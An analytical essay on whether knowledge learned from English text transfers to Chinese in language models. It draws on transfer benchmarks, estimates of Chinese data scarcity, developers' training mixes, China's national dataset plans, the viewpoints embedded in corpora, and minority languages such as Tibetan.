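Cross-lingual transfer has improved for reasoning, but there is no clear sign that it has improved for obscure facts. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) compared twenty models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* They first had to deal with a flaw in the transfer score. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time in English and half the time in Chinese. When the English answer is right, the Chinese one will be right only half the time, so the transfer score is 50% even though no knowledge was lost between the languages.

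To avoid this, they asked each question ten times in each language and fitted a line

T = m · S

where S is the success rate in the source language and T the average rate in the others. A value of m = 1 means that changing the language costs nothing. The correction matters. Between the smaller and the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, the transfer score on ECLeKTic rose from 53.5% to 61%, while m stayed at about 0.82. The larger model knew more but was no better at carrying it across.

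The median m rose from 0.90 in the older group of models to 0.97 in the newer group on school mathematics, and from 0.75 to 0.93 on a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Bajpai and colleagues consider transfer nearly solved on both tests. Their fitting method placed some recent models in the older group, including Claude Opus 4.7 on the academic test, so not every new model has made the same progress. Some newer models may have seen the test questions in training.

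They found no such improvement on ECLeKTic and describe progress there as stalled. Averaged over all models, m was 0.79 between languages with the same script and 0.62 between languages with different scripts. Script made almost no difference in mathematics. This is roughly what one would expect if the models share methods of reasoning but still attach facts to names as written in a particular language. Size alone is unlikely to fix this, because *LiveCLKTBench*, a test of knowledge transfer in five languages, also found that the gains diminish as models grow.

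Bajpai and colleagues think that recall without search matters less in practice now that models can look things up. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, tested what happens after a successful search. They gave models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language such as Chinese, and asked about events too recent for the models to have learned about in training. When only one article contained the answer, closed models, including GPT-5.5, generally found it whichever language the question was in. Three smaller open models did worse, with gaps of 12 to 18 percentage points between the languages. When the articles contradicted each other, the models tended to follow the one in the language of the question, so users asking in Chinese and in English could get different answers from the same two articles.

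## What the argument means for Chinese models and Chinese data

By February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, reporters were asking why no Chinese company had anything like it. A common answer was that good Chinese text was scarce. If Li Wei is right that most of what a model learns is not tied to one language, this answer is incomplete at best, because Chinese developers can also train on English text.

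### How short the supply is

An article by Xiao Fang (肖芳), a reporter for the business news outlet Jiemian, drew wide attention that month, and *China's ChatGPT Fever* (Zhang, 2023) translated parts of it. Xiao cited a Peking University professor's figures that in 2021 English accounted for 60.4% of the world's ten million top-ranked websites and Chinese for only 1.4%, although the two languages had similar numbers of internet users. Xiao blamed Chinese internet companies, saying they had filled the web with material for killing time, put few books online and closed their platforms to one another.

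The linguistics blog Language Log, in *Vignettes of quality data impoverishment in the world of PRC AI*, quoted a Financial Times report from the same week. Analysts told the newspaper that Plato, an early chatbot from the search company Baidu, could not answer when Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, was born. This is an odd example of a shortage of text, because Ma is one of the best-known businessmen in China and Chinese writers must have given his birthday many times. Plato probably failed because it was a weak model.

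Estimates of the shortage differ widely. By Xiao's figures, English has 43 times as many leading websites as Chinese. The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026) repeats the complaint with newer figures of 49% for English and 1.3% for Chinese, a ratio of about 38. But in *突破人工智能大模型的“数据瓶颈”* (2025), a proposal for a national corpus platform published in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Li Xingteng, Feng Feng and Huang Liqiang estimate that there is only about eight times as much English text as Chinese. A count of websites is a poor measure of text because sites vary enormously in size, and a lot of Chinese writing is inside apps such as WeChat, whose owner does not share it with other developers.

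Much of the missing text exists, but developers cannot get access to it. According to HotAir's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms* (2025), China's courts put 23 million rulings online in 2020 and only 3 million in 2023. In *人工智能公共语料库建设、共享与开放*, Wang Xiang, He Dan and Zheng Lei (2026) concluded that local governments share so little text for training because officials don't understand what is wanted, have no incentive to provide it, lack the skills, or fear the legal and security risks. Publishers have also begun to resist. Huaxia Publishing House printed a warning against training AI on the text in one of its new translations.

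In 2025 a rumour spread that, on the contrary, Chinese text gives a model an advantage. According to the rumour, the Chinese company DeepSeek succeeded because Chinese characters carry three times as much information as English ones and save 30% of the computing. The Taiwan FactCheck Center rejected this. DeepSeek's competitors also train on several languages, including Chinese, and the centre attributed DeepSeek's results mainly to its training methods.

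### What a developer could take from English

Jordan Schneider, the editor of ChinaTalk, which published Zhang's article, wrote in an added note that he doubted the quality of discussion in a language would determine the quality of its models. A month later, a commenter on the Language Log post, liuyao, asked whether a good corpus in any one language would benefit all the others, since little of ChatGPT's text was said to be in languages other than English.

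On Li Wei's view, the answer is largely yes. The following reconstructs what his view would mean for a developer and is not his own wording. Suppose that the developer has C tokens of Chinese text on some subject and E tokens of English. Let τ be the value of an English token, compared with a Chinese one, when a user asks about the subject in Chinese. The usable amount of text is then

U = C + τ · E

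With eight times as much English as Chinese, E = 8C, and the result depends on τ as follows:

| Value of an English token (τ) | Usable text (U) |
|---|---|
| 0 | C |
| 1/8 | 2C |
| 1/2 | 5C |
| 1 | 9C |

Li Wei's view can therefore matter in practice even if it is only partly right. Even if an English token were only an eighth as useful as a Chinese one, adding the English text would double the developer's effective supply of training data.

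The weakness of the formula is that τ varies with the subject. The experiments on recall suggest that it is close to 1 for school mathematics and much lower for obscure facts attached to names. Where E is almost zero, as for the rulings of a county court in Gansu, the value of τ hardly matters. A developer who accepted Li Wei's view would take mathematics, science and general knowledge from English text and collect Chinese text mainly to teach the model Chinese expression and local matters.

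The ability to follow instructions may transfer between languages especially easily. Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind InstructGPT, wrote in February 2023 that the model had learned to follow instructions in other languages even though his team had trained it almost exclusively on English ones. He added that they still did not know why. If this holds for other models, a Chinese company can teach its chatbot to be helpful largely with English examples.

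Developers can also use English text without relying on transfer between languages inside a model. They can have one model translate English textbooks into Chinese and then train another on the translations. Li Xingteng and his co-authors recommend machine-generated text of this general kind as a supplement, provided that someone checks its quality. Translating English text can fill gaps in Chinese writing about chemistry, but it can't supply Chinese court rulings.

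### What Chinese developers have done

GLM-130B, an early Chinese model that Tsinghua University released in 2022, was trained on more than 400 billion tokens, about half English and half Chinese. According to the Financial Times report, Baidu's ERNIE used mostly Chinese text and added English from Wikipedia and Reddit. So Chinese developers were not relying on Chinese text alone, even when complaints about it were loudest.

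DeepSeek's training data grew quickly after that. Li Xingteng and his co-authors report about 2 trillion tokens of Chinese and English for its first large model, 8.1 trillion in several languages for DeepSeek-V2 and 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3. The company also raised the proportion of mathematics and programming in V3's data. The language of the surrounding text matters least in these subjects, so adding more of them is one way around a shortage of Chinese prose.

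By late 2025, though, Chinese made up more than 60% of the training data of most Chinese models and 80% for some, as Wang Yunshan (王云杉, 2025) reported in *大模型如何更懂“中国话”*, an article in the People's Daily. If developers used all the available text, at the estimated eight parts English to one part Chinese, only 11% would be Chinese. To reach 60% while using each Chinese text once, they would have to discard eleven-twelfths of the English. More likely, they repeat the Chinese text or have text of their own that the estimate leaves out.

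Either way, they do not behave as if an English token were as good as a Chinese one. This counts only a little against a strong reading of Li Wei's view, because their customers write mostly in Chinese and Chinese officials want them to use Chinese data. Wang also did not compare models with different mixes, so the figures don't show that a model with 60% Chinese does better than one with 30%.

### Law, medicine and style

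Project TAME, a Taiwanese model, is a good test of how much local text helps. Its developers trained it on nearly 500 billion tokens from partners in specialised fields. Taipei Times' *New traditional Chinese LLM beats GPT-4o* reported that on nearly 3,000 questions from local exams for university students, lawyers, practitioners of traditional medicine, tour guides and drivers, its accuracy was 6.8% higher than that of second-placed Claude Opus and 9.3% higher than GPT-4o's. It also scored higher than 89% of the people who took the previous year's bar exam.

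So local text clearly helped. But the American models had no such partners in Taiwan and still came fairly close on exams about Taiwanese law and roads. Some of their performance must come from local text from the web, and some from the large part of law, medicine and driving that is much the same everywhere.

Even a government can struggle to collect the text that would close the rest of the gap. Taiwan's Control Yuan (監察院), which investigates other public bodies, found that the team behind TAIDE, the Taiwanese model built on Llama 3, had been left to gather its own material. The team had obtained only 58 datasets from the public sector, and only two of those were available in full on the government's open-data platform.

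Idiom is a more doubtful case. Wang begins the People's Daily article with the phrase 看车, literally "look car". It means "watch out for cars" when said to someone crossing the road, and "look at cars" when said of a visit to a motor show. Wang takes this as a reason to supply more Chinese data. A model does need Chinese text to learn both uses, but 看车 combines two very common words, and the rest of the sentence shows which use is meant. The example also fits Li Wei's argument rather well, since one surface form has two meanings that English expresses with different words.

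Zhao Yanjun (赵艳军), a manager at the speech-technology company iFlytek, gave Wang a better example. In Chinese medicine a patient may suffer from 上火, literally "rising fire", or from 湿气, "dampness". English-speaking doctors diagnose neither, so English text contains little about how a practitioner reasons from one symptom to the next. Zhao worries that a model trained on English develops an English way of thinking and misjudges such ideas. The example doesn't fully support that worry, because the model may only have been trained on too little text about 上火. In that case, more text on Chinese medicine would help regardless of which language the model "thinks" in.

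Li Wei's view already allows for most of this, since it leaves idiom, register and purely local facts to Chinese text. It doesn't settle how much of that text a model needs, though a model seems to need little to learn register. In February 2023, a notice written by ChatGPT, announcing that Hangzhou would end its licence-plate restrictions on driving, spread widely among the city's residents, who took it for a real government document. Zhang took the convincing officialese as a sign that the model had read many Chinese government documents. It must have read some, but Chinese was a small part of its training text.

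Natural style is harder to get right than officialese, as the complaints that Wilkins reported in 2026 show. The repetition behind those complaints probably comes from how developers judge a model's answers after pretraining, so more Chinese text may not fix it. If the people or programs judging the answers reward a stock phrase every time, the model will overuse it no matter how many Chinese novels it was trained on. Better judges of Chinese would probably improve ChatGPT's style more than another trillion characters of training text.

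### What the official datasets contain

Li Xingteng and his co-authors proposed a central platform to catalogue data from the whole country, with regional platforms to store and process it. They suggested several operators, including the National Data Administration and the state telecom companies. The government has since made considerable progress in this direction. On June 8, 2026, it issued a plan to build datasets for industry and test them in real applications by the end of 2028.

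The plan is mainly about data for particular fields, not Chinese prose. The April draft, the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), names 23 fields, from farming and weather services to robots and self-driving cars, but does not include Chinese-language text as a field of its own. It calls for images, video, sensor readings and scientific data as well as text. The final version's aims include expert annotation, quality standards and a market in which companies pay for data, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026).

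The sizes of the datasets support the same conclusion. At the end of June 2026, China had about 120,000 high-quality datasets totaling 1,565 petabytes, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). At four bytes per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3 would take up about 0.06 petabytes. The official datasets are more than 20,000 times as large, so they can hardly be mostly text. 钛媒体's *中文互联网基础语料4.0发布，数据量120GB* (2026) reported the release of the fourth version of a basic corpus of Chinese web text, which is only 120 gigabytes. At three bytes per character, it would hold about 40 billion characters. Even if every character counted as a token, that would be about 0.3% of what DeepSeek-V3 used.

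One would most expect English text to suffice in science. In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences and nearly a hundred partners opened a scientific corpus called Aocang, named after the largest state granary of the Qin dynasty, according to China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026). Zhao Guangli (赵广立, 2026) reported in *中国科学院建科技语料“粮仓”，给AI喂“好粮”* that its sources include 150 million papers, 120 million patents and 5 million books. In *大模型要“读懂”科学需要怎样的科技语料？* (2026), the engineer Sun Ninghui (孙凝晖) told Guangming Daily that scientific material, unlike ordinary web text, comes with physical constraints and margins of error, so simply accumulating it is not enough.

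None of this conflicts with Li Wei's view. Sun's complaint would apply equally to English papers, and a steelworks' furnace readings are not on the web in any language. The policy mostly no longer addresses the shortage that reporters described in 2023. Transfer between languages can save a developer from collecting chemistry textbooks in a second language, but it can't supply data that nobody has published.

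### Viewpoints

Text also carries opinions, so a model that learns to predict the next word of a newspaper editorial learns what opinions its author would express. Li Xingteng and his co-authors argue that a model trained on English text will inevitably fit mainstream Western values better, and they fear that such models could become tools for steering public opinion. They want more text that reflects traditional Chinese culture and local values. Li Dong (李栋, 2024), who works at the library of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *建设新时代中国特色中文人工智能语料库的思考* that the political leaning of a model's answers depends mainly on its training corpus. Li Dong calls for a corpus with the correct political direction.

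Li Wei's view does not answer this objection and, if anything, strengthens it. If a model can carry a date from English text into a Chinese answer, it can carry a judgement across too.

But a model can learn that people hold an opinion without adopting it. One that has read both sides of a border dispute may represent both, and the language of the question may influence which it repeats, much as the models that Ki and colleagues tested tended to follow the article in the user's language. Later stages of training also matter. Li Xingteng and his co-authors themselves note that fine-tuning and human feedback call for data in line with human values. Since these stages need far less text than pretraining, a developer who dislikes a model's outlook can try to change it with thousands of examples before replacing trillions of tokens of English. The change may be shallow, and the original outlook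 may return on subjects the examples did not cover.

It is also unclear whose outlook Chinese text would supply. In October 2023, a Taiwanese research institution withdrew a model it had adapted to traditional Chinese after the model produced disputed content. The Control Yuan linked the incident to the shortage of text in the traditional script and said control over AI and data was important for the survival of Taiwan's culture and values. Officials in Beijing say similar things about China. But a corpus with what Li Dong calls the correct political direction would hardly satisfy the Control Yuan, even though it would be in Chinese.

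Some Chinese corpora are built largely for the viewpoint they express. Xinhua's *“新华语典”携手多方共建工业互联网语料底座* (2026) describes the agency's AI system for political news as guided by mainstream values and built on more than a trillion characters of text. Hoffman (2026), in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, sees a desire for social control behind the national dataset plans as well. Evidence about transfer has no bearing on such projects, because their sponsors care about which opinions a model expresses and would want the Chinese text even if English text could give the model the same knowledge.

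### Tibetan and other minority languages

Mandarin is to speakers of China's minority languages what English is to Mandarin speakers. Tibetan text is far scarcer than Mandarin text, so a Chinese model has to transfer most of its knowledge from other languages to be useful in Tibetan. Even then, its Tibetan may be too limited to express that knowledge, a problem ChatGPT had with Taiwan's smaller languages.

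Translated text, which might help a model connect Tibetan and Chinese, is also scarce. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 24th China National Conference on Computational Linguistics* (edited by Sun, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to create more of it from existing sentence pairs. A large language model recombines the pairs' parts, sentence patterns and styles, and two rounds of automatic checks remove the bad results. The method gives a translation system more varied examples. But it relies on a model that already handles Tibetan, and recombining old sentences is unlikely to add much new vocabulary.

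The objection about viewpoints also applies here. If a model trained on English text reflects a Western outlook, as Li Xingteng and his co-authors believe, then a model that answers Tibetan users with knowledge from Mandarin text should reflect the outlook of that text.
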